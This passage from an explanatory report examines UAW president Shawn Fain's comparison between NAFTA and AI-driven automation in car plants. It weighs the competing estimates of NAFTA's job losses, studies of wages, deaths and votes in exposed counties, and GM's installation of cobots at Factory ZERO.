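NAFTA was a single text that later governments could renegotiate, whereas automation arrives through thousands of separate purchases, with no equivalent of a customs check. Fain can answer that this is a reason to set terms early. Some economists share his urgency, and in July 2026 hundreds called for immediate action on AI's economic effects, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). Equitable Growth (2026) drew on the history of aid for workers displaced by trade and argued that limiting the harm should come first, partly by strengthening workers' bargaining power.

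### A plant with 2,000 workers

A hypothetical plant shows the difference between moving production and automating it. Suppose 2,000 workers build 200,000 cars a year, or 100 cars each. If the company moves the plant abroad, all 2,000 workers lose their jobs. If automation instead cuts the labour needed for each car by 20%, each worker can build 125 cars a year, and the plant needs 1,600 workers to build the same number of cars. To keep all 2,000 workers, it has to build and sell 250,000 cars a year.

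| What happens | Cars a year | Jobs left |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 200,000 | 2,000 |
| The plant moves abroad | 0 | 0 |
| Automation, same output | 200,000 | 1,600 |
| Automation, output up by 25% | 250,000 | 2,000 |
| No automation, sales down by 20% | 160,000 | 1,600 |

The last row puts Fiorani's warning into numbers. If refusing to automate loses the plant a fifth of its sales, as many jobs disappear as automation would have eliminated. If it loses less than that, the workers are better off refusing, at least while sales hold up. The argument about competition therefore depends on how many customers a slower plant would lose, and Fiorani gave no figure.

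The example also makes automation look much milder than relocation, especially once suppliers are counted. The UAW cites an estimate that every job in a final assembly plant supports 10 to 18 others, so closing this plant would put 20,000 to 36,000 more jobs at risk. Not all of them would disappear, since some suppliers could sell to other plants. The union likens a closure to a bomb that devastates the local economy and tax base "for generations". If the plant were automated instead, it would still need as many seats and tyres as before and would still pay local taxes.

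Automation may even be what keeps the plant in the country, so the choice might be between 1,600 jobs and none. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of North American Manufacturing* cites OECD research that links the spread of robots in rich countries to slower growth in offshoring since 2010, especially in labour-intensive industries.

But the example leaves out several things that count against automation, including the shops that lose 400 customers with steady pay, the speed at which the remaining 1,600 people have to work, and whether the 400 workers retire or get laid off. It also leaves out a point in automation's favor, which is any jobs building and repairing the robots, though those jobs may be in another town.

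It also assumes that there are buyers for the extra 50,000 cars. Suppose assembly labour makes up 10% of a car's price. Cutting that labour cost by a fifth lowers the price by only 2%, which is unlikely to raise sales by 25%. The plant would have to take the sales from other plants.

Fain's answer is that those sales could come from replacing imports. American plants built 10.1 million cars in 2025, 61 for every 100 that Americans bought, and the UAW says they could have built another 4.9 million. If every plant automated like this one, they would need to build about 2.5 million more cars to keep all their workers. Tariffs or quotas could, in principle, create that demand.

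This works for only one round of automation. If the plant cuts its labour per car by 20% three times over, 1,024 of the original 2,000 jobs remain at the same output. To keep everyone, American plants would have to nearly double their production, to more cars than the country buys. The difference between automation and relocation is then much smaller, and Fain's comparison looks less far-fetched.

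### The objection from the left

Some critics on the left think Fain is angry about the wrong thing. In the World Socialist Web Site's *UAW white paper “Trade and the American Dream”* (2026), Jerry White and Tom Hall accuse the union of blaming "trade, not capitalism" for the loss of industry and the fall in real wages, and they call this nationalism.

The critics believe the union's leaders want a share in running Trump's trade war while helping employers cut jobs at home. They say that just as the UAW released the paper, it was pushing through an agreement to let International close its truck plant in Springfield, Ohio. They also note that Mack workers voted 73% against a contract Fain had endorsed during the 2023 strike that the paper celebrates.

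A tariff that brings work to Michigan takes it from workers in Mexico, who may have the same employer as the workers in Michigan. The World Socialist Web Site (2025) recalled that GM workers in Silao, Mexico, acted in support of GM's American strikers in 2019. On this view, the Mexican and American workers had more in common with each other than with the company.

By the same argument, the problem with AI would be who owns the machines. Bergman, the laid-off worker at Factory ZERO, came close to this view when he said technology could give workers a shorter week without loss of pay, but that bosses and billionaires use it "to pad profits and lay off workers".

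Autor made a related point to Mounk, though he is not a socialist critic of the union. He drew on the science fiction writer Ted Chiang, who holds that people's fears of automation are really fears of capitalism. Autor noted that workers' share of American national income, once above 60%, has fallen by about eight percentage points over a couple of decades. Most people own little besides their ability to work, so they have little to fall back on if machines make that ability less valuable.

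Fain's side can reply that it blames the trade deals and the companies, not Mexican workers. Fain wrote in the UAW's white paper that NAFTA "pitted worker against worker across borders". In 2024 the union set up a project to support independent Mexican unions, and it has staff in Mexico City. It wants a North American minimum wage for each manufacturing industry, which plants would have to pay to ship goods across borders without tariffs. It also wants unions to bargain across borders over working hours and safety.

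Other opponents of NAFTA make the same argument. *Democratizing North American Trade*, from the Political Economy Research Institute at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, describes such agreements as setting workers in different countries against each other. A union can therefore attack a trade deal without attacking foreigners.

The union's proposed quotas are harder to defend this way. To avoid a 25% tariff, a carmaker would have to build one car in the United States for every car it sells there, and the UAW supports similar quotas in Canada and Mexico. But Mexico makes 249 cars for every 100 sold there. At today's sales, a one-to-one rule in all three countries would cut Mexican production by about 60%. The union expects higher wages to let Mexicans buy more cars, but they would have to buy two and a half times as many to prevent that cut. Until they did, much of the American gain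 would come from losses to Mexican car workers, as the critics say.

AI brings Fain closer to these critics. When a robot replaces an American worker in Michigan, the job doesn't go to Mexico, so there is no foreign worker to blame. His complaint on Capitol Hill that billionaires wanted all the profits was also about ownership. They still disagree on the remedy, because Fain wants a larger share of what the machines produce but would not change who owns them.

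Fain has called for a 32-hour week. In the example, 1,600 people working 40 hours a week put in as much time as 2,000 people working 32, so the shorter week would save every job even if sales didn't grow. But if weekly pay stayed the same, the workers would take the whole saving as free time, and the company would have bought the robots without cutting its wage bill. Few owners would invest on those terms, so Fain would probably have to settle for part of the saving. A socialist would answer that workers who owned the plant could keep all of it.

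## How many jobs NAFTA cost

Fain said on Capitol Hill that NAFTA had destroyed millions of jobs and thousands of communities. Estimates of the national job loss range from almost nothing to more than four million, mainly because researchers counted different things. Some counted every factory job that disappeared after 1993. Others counted the jobs that imports from Mexico displaced and subtracted the jobs that exports supported. Economists have also compared places that faced heavy Mexican competition with places that faced little, and these comparisons are the best evidence of the harm NAFTA did.

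### The forecasts of 1993

The Clinton administration forecast that exports to Mexico would create 200,000 new jobs by 1995, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *Trade deficit with Mexico has resulted in 682,900 U.S. jobs lost*. Public Citizen's *NAFTA's Legacy* (2019), a factsheet from a consumer group critical of the agreement, says Clinton promised 200,000 jobs a year for five years. That total of one million is closer to the "millions" Fain remembers hearing.

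In September 1993, the White House released a letter in which 283 economists, including 12 Nobel laureates, urged Congress to approve NAFTA (Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues, 2021, *Local Economic and Political Effects of Trade Deals*). The economists rejected the idea that it would "spur an exodus of U.S. jobs to Mexico". They thought the tariff cuts would be too gradual to eliminate many jobs.

Ross Perot, a Texas billionaire who won 19% of the vote in the 1992 presidential election, predicted "a giant sucking sound going south". He argued that a company paying $12 to $14 an hour at home could move to Mexico, pay a dollar an hour, and spend nothing on health care or pensions.

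The US trade balance with Mexico turned out worse than the optimists had expected, going from a surplus of $1.7 billion in 1993 to a large deficit a year after NAFTA took effect. Tariffs also fell quickly, with half of all those on Mexican goods ending in the first year. But Perot was not necessarily right about jobs, since a country's trade deficit can grow without its total employment falling.

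### Where the large totals come from

The UAW says in its white paper that the United States has lost over 4.2 million manufacturing jobs since 1993. Public Citizen got a similar figure, nearly 4.3 million, from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' count of manufacturing jobs. Both figures are the difference between the number of jobs on two dates, so they include jobs lost to Chinese imports, machines and recessions. Public Citizen concedes that NAFTA did not cause all of the loss, and the UAW mentions China's entry into the World Trade Organization in the same passage as its total.

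The timing of the job losses also counts against blaming NAFTA for most of them. Public Citizen's figure of 4.3 million was a quarter of all manufacturing jobs, so there must have been about 17 million in 1993. There were still about 17 million in 2000, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NAFTA and the USMCA*, and only 11 million in 2010. Factories then regained some of the lost jobs. All of the net loss therefore came after NAFTA's first six years, and most of its tariff cuts were complete by then.

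NAFTA could still have destroyed many jobs in the 1990s. The American economy was booming, and in the national total, new jobs in one industry can offset losses in another.

A narrower count comes from the Labor Department, which certifies workers who lost their jobs to trade for federal aid. By October 2019 the department had certified more than 980,000 jobs as lost to imports from Canada or Mexico, or to factories moving there, a little under 40,000 a year. Public Citizen considers this a serious undercount because the aid programme excluded many kinds of workers for NAFTA's first decade and counted only people who knew about it and applied.

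In other ways the same count exaggerates NAFTA's effect. Some of the imports would have arrived without the agreement. The figure is also a gross loss, so it doesn't subtract any jobs the same trade created.

The Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with close ties to unions, published the best-known net figure. Scott's *Heading South* estimated that the trade deficit with Mexico had displaced 682,900 American jobs by 2010, which the UAW rounds to "nearly 700,000". Scott reasons that exports support jobs at home, while imports replace goods that Americans would otherwise have made, so when imports grow faster than exports, more jobs are displaced than supported. The 2010 deficit was $97.2 billion, or about $142,000 for each job displaced.

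The UAW describes all of these jobs as "lost", but Scott counts only 116,400 of them as likely losses to the economy as a whole. Those were the jobs displaced between 2007 and 2010, when other work was scarce. In better years, most people who lost a job to imports could eventually find another, though often at lower pay.

The result depends on which countries and years the method covers. Scott and Ratner, in *NAFTA's Cautionary Tale*, had earlier estimated 1,015,291 jobs lost by 2004, including those attributed to the deficit with Canada. Scott later estimated that the deficit with Mexico alone had cost about 850,000 jobs by 2013. The larger problem is that the method attributes all growth in the deficit to NAFTA. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, Scott and another critic of the agreement, Dean Baker, accept that some of the extra imports would have come without NAFTA.

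### What government economists found

*The Effects of NAFTA on U.S.-Mexican Trade and GDP* (Arnold, 2003) is a study for the Congressional Budget Office, which advises Congress on economic questions. Arnold used a statistical model to simulate trade between the two countries with and without the agreement. His results suggested that 85% of the growth in American exports to Mexico between 1993 and 2001, and 91% of the growth in imports from Mexico, would have happened without NAFTA.

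Arnold blamed the new trade deficit on events other than NAFTA. At the end of 1994 the Mexican peso collapsed, losing a third of its real value within months, and Mexico's economy then shrank by nearly 10%. Mexicans could afford fewer American goods, while Mexican goods became cheaper for Americans, who were buying more because the US economy was booming.

Arnold estimated that NAFTA itself slightly improved the American trade balance with Mexico in most years. This is plausible because Mexico had much higher tariffs to remove. Its average tariff fell from 12% to 1.3%, while the American tariff on Mexican goods fell from 2.1% to 0.2%. If Arnold is right, Scott's method would show a small gain in jobs when applied only to the trade that NAFTA caused.

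NAFTA's effect on investment is important to Fain's argument, but Arnold did not estimate it in detail because it was so hard to separate from the effect of Mexico's earlier reforms. He believed the effect was substantial, because NAFTA made Mexico a more profitable place to build factories, particularly assembly plants serving the American market. His model is therefore weakest on the UAW's main complaint, that companies move their plants. The model also ends in 2001, long before much of the growth in Mexican car production.

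Later official reviews reached similar conclusions. The Congressional Research Service's *The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA)* (2017) found neither the huge job losses critics had feared nor the large gains supporters had predicted. It noted that trade with Mexico equalled only 1.4% of the American economy in 1994. It also quoted a 2016 research review by the US International Trade Commission (USITC), an independent federal agency, which reported "little to no change in U.S. aggregate employment".

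USITC (2021) went further and estimated that American trade agreements since 1984 had together added 485,000 jobs. College-educated men gained the most. But the agency's model assumes full employment, so it cannot show workers spending years without a job after a plant closes. The Coalition for Prosperous America's *Comprehensive ITC Study Finds Little or No Benefit For U.S* makes this objection and adds that models that allow for unemployment often show that trade agreements did harm. An article published by WITA, a trade association in Washington, argues instead that the agency understated NAFTA's benefits by lumping Mexican trade together with Canadian trade, which was already largely free.

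Supporters of NAFTA outside government have found a small net loss. Gary Hufbauer and Cathleen Cimino-Isaacs of the Peterson Institute for International Economics, which favours free trade, estimated it at about 15,000 jobs a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Over 20 years that would be 300,000 jobs, less than half Scott's figure for a slightly shorter period.

| Estimate | What it counts | Period | Jobs |
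|---|---|---|---|
| UAW | Fall in all manufacturing jobs, from any cause | 1993–2025 | 4.2 million lost |
| Public Citizen | Jobs certified for federal aid because of trade with Canada and Mexico | 1994–2019 | 980,000 lost (gross) |
| Scott | Jobs displaced by the trade deficit with Mexico | 1993–2010 | 682,900 displaced (net) |
| Peterson Institute | Jobs lost to NAFTA minus jobs gained | 20 years | About 300,000 lost (net) |
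| USITC review of 2016 | Total American employment | Since 1994 | Little or no change |

### What happened in the places most exposed

National totals hide a great deal of local damage. Choi and colleagues measured it by comparing counties according to how much protection from Mexican competition they stood to lose. They began with the American tariff on each industry's Mexican competitors in 1990 and the strength of those competitors. They measured strength by dividing Mexico's share of world exports in that industry by its share of all world exports. A result of two means that Mexico was twice as important in that industry's exports as in world exports overall.

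They then calculated an average tariff for each county, giving more weight to industries that employed many local people and in which Mexico was strong:

Exposure = sum of (jobs × Mexican strength × tariff) ÷ sum of (jobs × Mexican strength)

This average was 7.7% in the most exposed quarter of counties and 0.3% in the least exposed quarter. The most exposed counties were mainly in the South and made textiles, clothing, shoes and leather goods. They were already poorer than the rest of the country.

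Employment in the exposed and least exposed counties moved together before 1994. The exposed counties then began to fall behind, and by 2000 they had lost between 4% and 7% of their jobs relative to the least exposed counties, or about two to three jobs for every 100 residents of working age. Choi and colleagues published the final version of the study in the American Economic Review in 2024. The American Economic Association's *The political consequences of NAFTA* (2024) puts the loss at roughly 6%.

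The result held up when the economists tested several other explanations. The peso's collapse made all Mexican goods cheaper, but the losses tracked the old tariffs, not Mexico's general strength as an exporter. Accounting for NAFTA's benefits, such as cheaper parts and easier exports, changed the estimate little because the agreement mostly helped and hurt the same industries. The estimate shrank most when the economists accounted for the share of residents with college degrees. This suggests that some of the damage came from a wider decline in places with few graduates, but most of the effect remained, and it was still large.

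The economists had expected people to leave, as Americans used to do when local jobs disappeared, but they found no fall in population. Most of the people who had lost their jobs stayed, and the effects on local life remained in the same areas.

A county average does not prove that the people in the exposed industries were the ones harmed. *The effect of free-trade agreements on local employment and politics*, a set of 2020 slides by Choi, Kuziemko and colleagues, follows individual workers instead. People who had worked in a typical exposed industry in 1988 were 3.4 percentage points less likely to have a job by 2000. The researchers describe a later version of this result as "somewhat noisy", but it is in the same direction.

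#### Wages

Shushanik Hakobyan and John McLaren had already used census data from 1990 and 2000 to relate changes in earnings to how much tariff protection each industry started with and how much it lost. *Trading Goods for Lives* (Finkelstein, Notowidigdo and Shi, 2026) cites their work as evidence that wages fell in more exposed areas.

Choi and colleagues point out that the method has difficulty separating the effect of an industry's old tariff from the effect of its tariff cut. Nearly every protected industry had lost all its protection by 2000, so the two were almost the same size. Hakobyan and McLaren had to rely on the few industries that kept some protection to tell the effects apart. The direction of the wage effect is therefore more certain than its size.

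Public Citizen makes a broader argument about pay. It says NAFTA harmed workers by replacing better jobs with worse ones. It accepts that recessions and government policy affect the number of jobs more than trade does, and that unemployment was largely stable under NAFTA. Of the displaced manufacturing workers who were back in work in 2017, two in five earned less than before, and one in four had taken a pay cut of more than 20%. These figures cover people who lost factory jobs for any reason, but they show how a worker could be badly hurt even if total employment stayed the same.

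#### Deaths

The UAW's white paper also blames NAFTA for deaths, and two recent studies support that claim. Finkelstein and colleagues compared death rates from 1986 to 2008 in the same 722 local labour markets as the studies of Chinese imports. They found that age-adjusted death rates over the 15 years after NAFTA rose by 1.9% more in the most exposed quarter of areas than in the least exposed quarter. In an area with average exposure, the increase was 0.68%, or about six more deaths a year per 100,000 people, from a starting rate of around 880.

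Men aged 25 to 44 in 1994 fared worst. Their death rate rose 8.9% more in the most exposed areas than in the least exposed, and they had also lost the most work. Suicides, drug deaths and deaths from most other major causes increased.

About half of the additional deaths were among people who were 65 or older when NAFTA began, and few of them can have lost a job to it. Most of these older people were women, particularly widows. Finkelstein and colleagues suspect that some had depended on money from children or grandchildren who were out of work, though they have only indirect evidence.

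In *The Silk Road of Ashes*, Noghanibehambari and Fletcher (2026) independently found that deaths among people aged 25 to 55 rose 2.1% in heavily exposed areas. By what they call a rough calculation, the death rate of people who lost their jobs because of NAFTA rose by about 7.3%.

The effect of job losses on death rates seems to depend heavily on which jobs disappear. Finkelstein and colleagues estimate that deaths rise by about 1.5% when trade reduces the share of people in work by one percentage point, but fall by about 0.5% when a recession does the same. Trade mainly eliminates factory jobs, and recessions that hit factories hard also raised death rates. According to the Becker Friedman Institute at the University of Chicago, the researchers suggest that well-paid, unionized, long-held factory jobs are especially hard to replace. If so, Fain has more reason than the leader of an office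 workers' union to fear that AI will repeat NAFTA's effects on health.

#### Votes

Fain also said that NAFTA left behind an angry working class. Before NAFTA, the most exposed counties were the most Democratic in U.S. House elections, and Republicans won only about 38% of the vote there. By the late 1990s and early 2000s, the Republican share in those counties had risen by about 4.4 percentage points more than in the least exposed counties.

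Other factors also drew voters to the Republicans in those years, including the party's national campaign of 1994 and the decline of unions. But in surveys of the same people in 1992 and 1994, those who wanted limits on imports moved towards the Republicans. The shift was largest among white voters, especially men and people without a college degree, and among social conservatives. Gavin Wright, one of the researchers, told the American Economic Association that union supporters felt Clinton had let them down. Some of the anger was about the vote in Congress itself and came before most of the job losses.

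### From counties to the whole country

Economists warn against adding up the job losses in the exposed counties to estimate NAFTA's national job losses, because a comparison between places only measures the difference between them. It leaves out any effect NAFTA had on all places equally.

Suppose two counties each start with 100,000 jobs, and that only the first faces Mexican competition. After NAFTA, the first has 6,000 fewer jobs than the second. Any of these three histories could produce that gap:

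| | Exposed county | Unexposed county | Gap | Change in total jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the exposed county is affected | 94,000 | 100,000 | 6,000 | −6,000 |
| Some work moves to the unexposed county | 97,000 | 103,000 | 6,000 | 0 |
| Both counties lose jobs | 92,000 | 98,000 | 6,000 | −10,000 |

Cheaper imports, for example, might leave shoppers everywhere with more money to spend, creating jobs in both counties. Or laid-off workers in the first county might stop buying goods made in the second. The comparison cannot detect either effect, so Choi and colleagues make no claim about whether NAFTA was good or bad for the country as a whole.

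Their figures still allow a rough estimate. The most exposed quarter consisted of about 730 counties with an average of 14,600 jobs each, so a loss of 4% to 7% would come to roughly 400,000 to 770,000 jobs by 2000. This assumes that NAFTA had no effect on the least exposed counties and leaves out smaller losses in the counties in between, so it could be too high or too low. But it is close to Scott's estimate, which he reached by a completely different method, and far below four million.

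### China and automation

Most of the factory jobs disappeared after 2000, when Chinese imports were surging. Gordon Hanson, an economist who studied that surge, told the Council on Foreign Relations that China had the largest effect on employment after 2000, "with technology second, and NAFTA far less important".

Estimates of China's share vary widely. Hanson, David Autor and David Dorn attributed about a quarter of the decline in manufacturing between 1990 and 2007 to Chinese imports, according to the slides by Choi and colleagues. Rogelberg reported 59.3%, but for 2001 to 2019, so the two figures are not directly comparable.

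It is fairer to compare China with Mexico using the same method for both. The Economic Policy Institute also estimated that the trade deficit with China eliminated 3.4 million jobs between 2001 and 2017, about five times Scott's figure for Mexico. So China accounts for far more lost jobs even by the critics' method, which probably exaggerates NAFTA's effect.

NAFTA did local damage distinct from that of the later surge in Chinese imports. The exposed counties began losing jobs in 1994, about eight years before that surge, and until 2004 Mexico sold more to the United States than China did. The two shocks also hit partly different places. When Choi and colleagues accounted for each area's exposure to China, their estimates hardly changed.

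The effect of automation is harder to separate, because companies bring in machines gradually and almost everywhere. Hanson ranked technology second without giving a number, while Heckman and Fang think automation caused most of the losses. Neither view explains the losses in the textile towns. Employment in American textile mills held steady at about half a million in the early 1990s, then dropped quickly in the middle of the decade. Machines had been replacing textile workers for generations, so it is very unlikely that automation happened to speed up suddenly in the year NAFTA took effect.

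NAFTA probably did much of its damage early and in a limited number of places, and China and automation probably caused far more of the national job losses. Fain has a stronger case when he blames NAFTA and "bad trade deals" together, as he did on Capitol Hill, than when he blames NAFTA alone. But the surge in Chinese imports followed China's entry into the World Trade Organization, so it is evidence about that decision rather than about NAFTA.

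### The car industry

The local studies are less informative about Fain's own members, who mostly build vehicles. Exposure in these studies depends on tariffs, and the tariff on passenger cars was already low, so a textile town counts as more exposed than a car town facing as much Mexican competition. The studies also cannot fully measure the effect of NAFTA's protections for investors, which probably mattered more to carmakers than the tariff cut did. Finkelstein and colleagues, who measured exposure somewhat differently, did find that parts of Michigan were highly exposed.

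The American car industry has lost about 350,000 jobs since 1994, a third of its total, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. The Mexican industry gained more than that over the same period, growing from 120,000 workers to 550,000. Brookings puts the Mexican total higher, at nearly 1.3 million, probably because it includes more parts makers.

The Congressional Research Service reports that American imports of vehicles and parts from Mexico rose from $11.1 billion in 1993 to $96 billion in 2016, while exports to Mexico rose from $7.5 billion to $27.2 billion. The United States had a small surplus with Mexico in parts in 1993, but by 2025, according to the UAW, it had a deficit of $79.2 billion in vehicles and $35.3 billion in parts.

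Some auto jobs moved to Mexico, including jobs at Belvidere. But the Detroit Three were also losing customers to foreign brands and using more robots, and both trends would have cut jobs without NAFTA. Hanson thinks the agreement may even have saved some jobs. Mexican plants lowered the carmakers' costs, and parts could cross the border several times before a car was finished, which kept some of the work in the United States. About 40% of the value of American imports from Mexico originally came from the United States, compared with 4% for imports from China.

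Nobody can observe how the industry would have done without NAFTA, so Hanson's claim is as hard to prove as the UAW's. But even if NAFTA had caused all 350,000 losses, they would be only about 8% of the UAW's figure of 4.2 million.

### What the country gained

NAFTA's gains were small and widely spread. Arnold estimated that it raised annual U.S. output by a few billion dollars at most, or a few hundredths of a percent. Other estimates go as high as 0.5%. One of the most detailed, by the economists Lorenzo Caliendo and Fernando Parro, found that NAFTA made Americans 0.08% better off overall and Mexicans 1.31%, while Canadians lost slightly.

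Finkelstein and colleagues use a related estimate from the same work, a permanent rise of 0.11% in real wages. For someone who spends $50,000 a year, that is worth about $55. They weigh this gain against the shorter lives they had found, using standard estimates of how much people would pay for an extra year of life. For a 45-year-old man, they find a net loss of 0.17% to 0.45% of his yearly spending.

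This calculation assumes that the local effects on deaths can be added up, so it has the same problem as the sum of county job losses. Finkelstein and colleagues call it "highly stylized" and do not present it as a conclusive assessment of NAFTA. But the gain from trade was so small that even a modest rise in deaths could outweigh it.

Economists at the Peterson Institute are more positive, estimating that the United States gained about $450,000 in higher productivity and lower prices for every net job lost. At 15,000 net jobs lost a year, that comes to almost $7 billion. In principle, this would have been enough to very generously compensate the people who lost out.

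### How far "millions" holds up

The best defence of Fain's figure rests on an estimate by NAFTA's supporters. They estimate that the agreement created nearly 200,000 export jobs a year, according to the Council on Foreign Relations. If there was still a net loss of 15,000 jobs a year, more than 200,000 people must have lost their jobs annually, or over four million in 20 years. It is fair for a union leader to count the gross loss, because a machinist who lost her job in Michigan was no better off when an exporter in Texas hired someone else.

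But a gross figure like this covers jobs displaced by Mexican imports in general, and Arnold's work suggests that most of those imports would have come without NAFTA. It also does not measure how long people were out of work, and it cannot support the claim that NAFTA left the country with millions fewer jobs. The evidence points to a net loss in the hundreds of thousands at most, and some serious economists think it was close to zero.

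"Thousands of communities destroyed" is also too strong if it refers to NAFTA alone. The most exposed quarter of the country was about 730 counties, and they lost a minority of their jobs. But the losses there lasted for years, few people could escape them by moving, and some died early. The economists who signed the 1993 letter had told Congress not to expect such losses. Fain exaggerates the number of jobs lost, but he is right that the reassurances were false for the people most exposed to NAFTA.

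## Whether AI and robots are cutting jobs in car plants

By June 2026, GM had installed about 50 collaborative robots (cobots) at Factory ZERO, and more than 1,000 members of the local union were out of work. James Cotton, the local's president, toured the plant to see the machines. "Our manpower is being taken away from us," he said, quoted in the Miami Herald's *GM, UAW face sudden high-stakes factory rift*. GM responded that it was adding cobots at plants across the company, and that those at Factory ZERO made the work safer and kept the plant competitive.

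The layoffs had little to do with robots. GM stopped production at the plant in the summer of 2025 and sent home 3,400 workers. According to Bloomberg's *GM Temporarily Cuts 5,500 Workers Amid EV Pressure* (2025), it planned to bring back about 2,200 of them in January on a single shift and keep the other 1,200 laid off indefinitely. A $7,500 federal tax credit for buyers of electric cars expired on 30 September, and GM's electric sales fell 43% in the last quarter of the year.

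On 16 March 2026, GM laid off another 1,300 workers, this time temporarily. *GM idles Detroit EV plant, temporarily laying off 1,300 workers* (Eckert and Shepardson, 2026) reported that the company was matching production to demand. Cotton gave much the same explanation that spring, blaming the end of the tax credit and the Trump administration's weaker limits on exhaust pollution, according to IBTimes UK's *GM Cancels Next-Gen Electric Trucks as 1,300 Laid-Off Workers Return*.

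News reports disagree about who was still out of work in June. Ars Technica's *GM installs robots at flagship EV factory after laying off 1,300 workers* (2026) says it was the people sent home in March, but IBTimes UK had already reported their return. The IBTimes UK account is more likely. The March layoff covered all the remaining workers, according to InsideEVs' *‘I Just Hope We Can Bounce Back’*, yet by June Cotton was worried about members working right beside the cobots. The people he described as laid off "indefinitely" were therefore probably the 1,200 from January. GM had kept the workers with the most seniority, according to Fox Business' *GM lays off over 1,700 workers indefinitely as EV demand slows*, so those left out were the newer ones.

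These workers are unlikely to return unless GM adds a second shift, and it has little reason to because sales are low. In the first three months of 2026, GM sold about 5,700 vehicles across the four models built at Factory ZERO. It has reportedly delayed the next versions from 2028 until at least 2030.

### Could the cobots stop workers being recalled?

Cotton's complaint makes more sense as a worry about the future. Suppose each cobot does the work of one person per shift. GM could then have recalled 50 people to the existing shift instead of installing the machines, and a second shift would also need 50 fewer people. That comes to 100 jobs, or about 8% of the 1,200. With 300 cobots, the total would be 600 jobs, or half.

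Andrew Bergman, one of the laid-off workers, accuses GM of using the layoffs to install machines "that can take away future work". This is easier in a half-empty plant because the company doesn't have to dismiss anyone to make room for a robot. If sales recover, some workers who were laid off because of the weak market could find that machines now do their jobs.

The union has filed formal grievances over the cobots, according to Geekspin's *Unions are furious after GM replaces 1,000 workers with 50 robots*. The headline exaggerates, since 50 robots could replace 1,000 workers only if each did the work of 20 people.

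### What carmakers have installed and what they have announced

Most of the machines now in car plants weld, carry or inspect things. Carmakers have more ambitious plans for later, and Hyundai's is the largest. Axios' *Hyundai plans 30,000 humanoid robots a year for factories by 2028* (2026) describes how the company would build Atlas, a humanoid robot developed by its robotics subsidiary Boston Dynamics, and introduce it gradually at its plant near Savannah, Georgia.

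| Company | Machines | Position in mid-2026 | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| GM, Factory ZERO | About 50 cobots, plus driverless forklifts and tuggers | In use | Miami Herald |
| Stellantis, North America | Cobots that bring parts to the line and help with fast, repetitive work | In use | Miami Herald |
| Hyundai, Georgia | More than 1,000 robots and automated vehicles, including robot dogs that check quality | In use | Miami Herald |
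| Hyundai, Georgia | Atlas humanoid robots | Planned from 2028 | Axios |
| Tesla | Optimus humanoid robots | In its factories, learning tasks | Haglund |
| Lear, Michigan | A "dark" seat factory for GM's Orion plant, highly automated | Opening | Haglund |
| Ford, Louisville | Three smaller assembly lines using robots and AI, for a $30,000 electric pickup | Announced in 2025 | Miami Herald |

Hyundai expects more than 8,000 people to work alongside machines at its Georgia plant once it is fully staffed. The Atlas robot is due to start there in January 2028 by sorting incoming parts, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *Hyundai reshapes vehicle production at Metaplant America*. Hyundai wants it to assemble components by 2030. Automotive Logistics reported that the company would test the robot on one process at a time before using it more widely.

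Kia, which belongs to the same group, would follow at its own Georgia plant in 2029. According to eWeek's *Hyundai Plans 25,000 ‘Atlas’ Humanoid Robots for Factories by 2028*, the group plans to use more than 25,000 of the robots in its factories. Hyundai plans to spread them across its factories and warehouses worldwide. If all of them went instead to American car plants and each replaced two people, they would eliminate about 50,000 jobs, or roughly 5% of the country's jobs making vehicles and parts.

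### What robots can do on an assembly line

Car plants automated welding and painting first. In both, a robot works on a rigid metal body that arrives in nearly the same position every time, so it can repeat one movement thousands of times. Final assembly is much harder to automate because workers push wiring through openings, fit carpets and hoses that bend, and feel for clips they can't see. They also switch between versions of a car and notice when a part doesn't fit.

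The cobots at Factory ZERO already do final assembly work, attaching parts to vehicles at fixed stations. To replace an assembler entirely, a robot would have to move between jobs and handle soft or awkward parts at the speed of the line.

Atlas could not do this at the start of 2026. The Atlanta Journal-Constitution (2026) reported that leaders of Boston Dynamics said the robot lacked the dexterity to threaten many jobs. The leaders had an interest in reassuring workers, but also in making the robot sound capable, so their admission is believable. But it applies to the 2026 robot, and Hyundai's plan depends on a much better one by 2030. Even the first task, parts sequencing, is work that people do now. They pick out parts and arrange them in the order the cars will need them.

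Carmakers can also change the car to suit the robot. Ford plans to build its new truck in sections on three separate lines, so installing parts takes fewer awkward movements. Sam Fiorani, the AutoForecast analyst who thinks carmakers must automate to compete, said automation is easier to introduce in electric vehicle plants. Companies have spent more than a century refining assembly lines for petrol cars, and new machines are harder to fit into them.

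For this reason, the slump that emptied half of Factory ZERO and cost Cotton's members their jobs may slow the spread of robots at other plants, which would give workers there some time. WardsAuto reported that GM, Ford and Stellantis have all moved production back towards petrol vehicles.

### GM's automation drive of the 1980s

Factory ZERO used to be Detroit-Hamtramck Assembly, the plant where GM's robots painted each other in the 1980s. Roger Smith, then GM's chief executive, also turned an axle plant in Saginaw, Michigan, into what he called a "lights-out" factory, where the only people inside supervised the robots and computers. Smith meant it as a test for factories of the future, but such plants did not become the norm. Haglund recalls that the automation drive was chaotic and damaged GM's relations with the UAW.

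Robots of that period mostly followed a fixed path, so engineers had to foresee every variation. If a car body stopped slightly out of place, or the program contained a mistake, the robot could paint or weld the wrong thing. Today's robots can use cameras to find a part and sensors to detect resistance, and with AI they can learn a movement from examples. These abilities address one of the main weaknesses of Smith's machines, but a single faulty robot can still hold up everyone further down the line.

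Smith was wrong about how soon machines would take over, but the labour needed to build a car kept falling after he left. Marick Masters, a professor at Wayne State University in Detroit, estimates that the hours needed to build a vehicle have dropped by 50% to 70% since the 1980s, according to the Miami Herald. Official figures fit his estimate. Output per hour in American vehicle assembly more than doubled between 1987 and 2024, so the same output took 54% fewer hours.

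Smith's failure is therefore weak evidence that car workers are safe, but better evidence against forecasts of sudden change, since most of the labour disappeared gradually over decades. Masters expects the next stage to have "enormous effects" but thinks nobody can yet know how large they will be.

### Jobs in the official figures

The number of people making vehicles and parts in the United States is rising slightly. It was 965,500 in October 2026, 9,900 more than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Automotive Industry*. The latest monthly figures are preliminary. But when Fain spoke in April, the industry had 15,700 fewer jobs than a year earlier, according to the bureau's *All Employees, Motor Vehicles and Parts*. In December 2025 the yearly fall had been 36,800.

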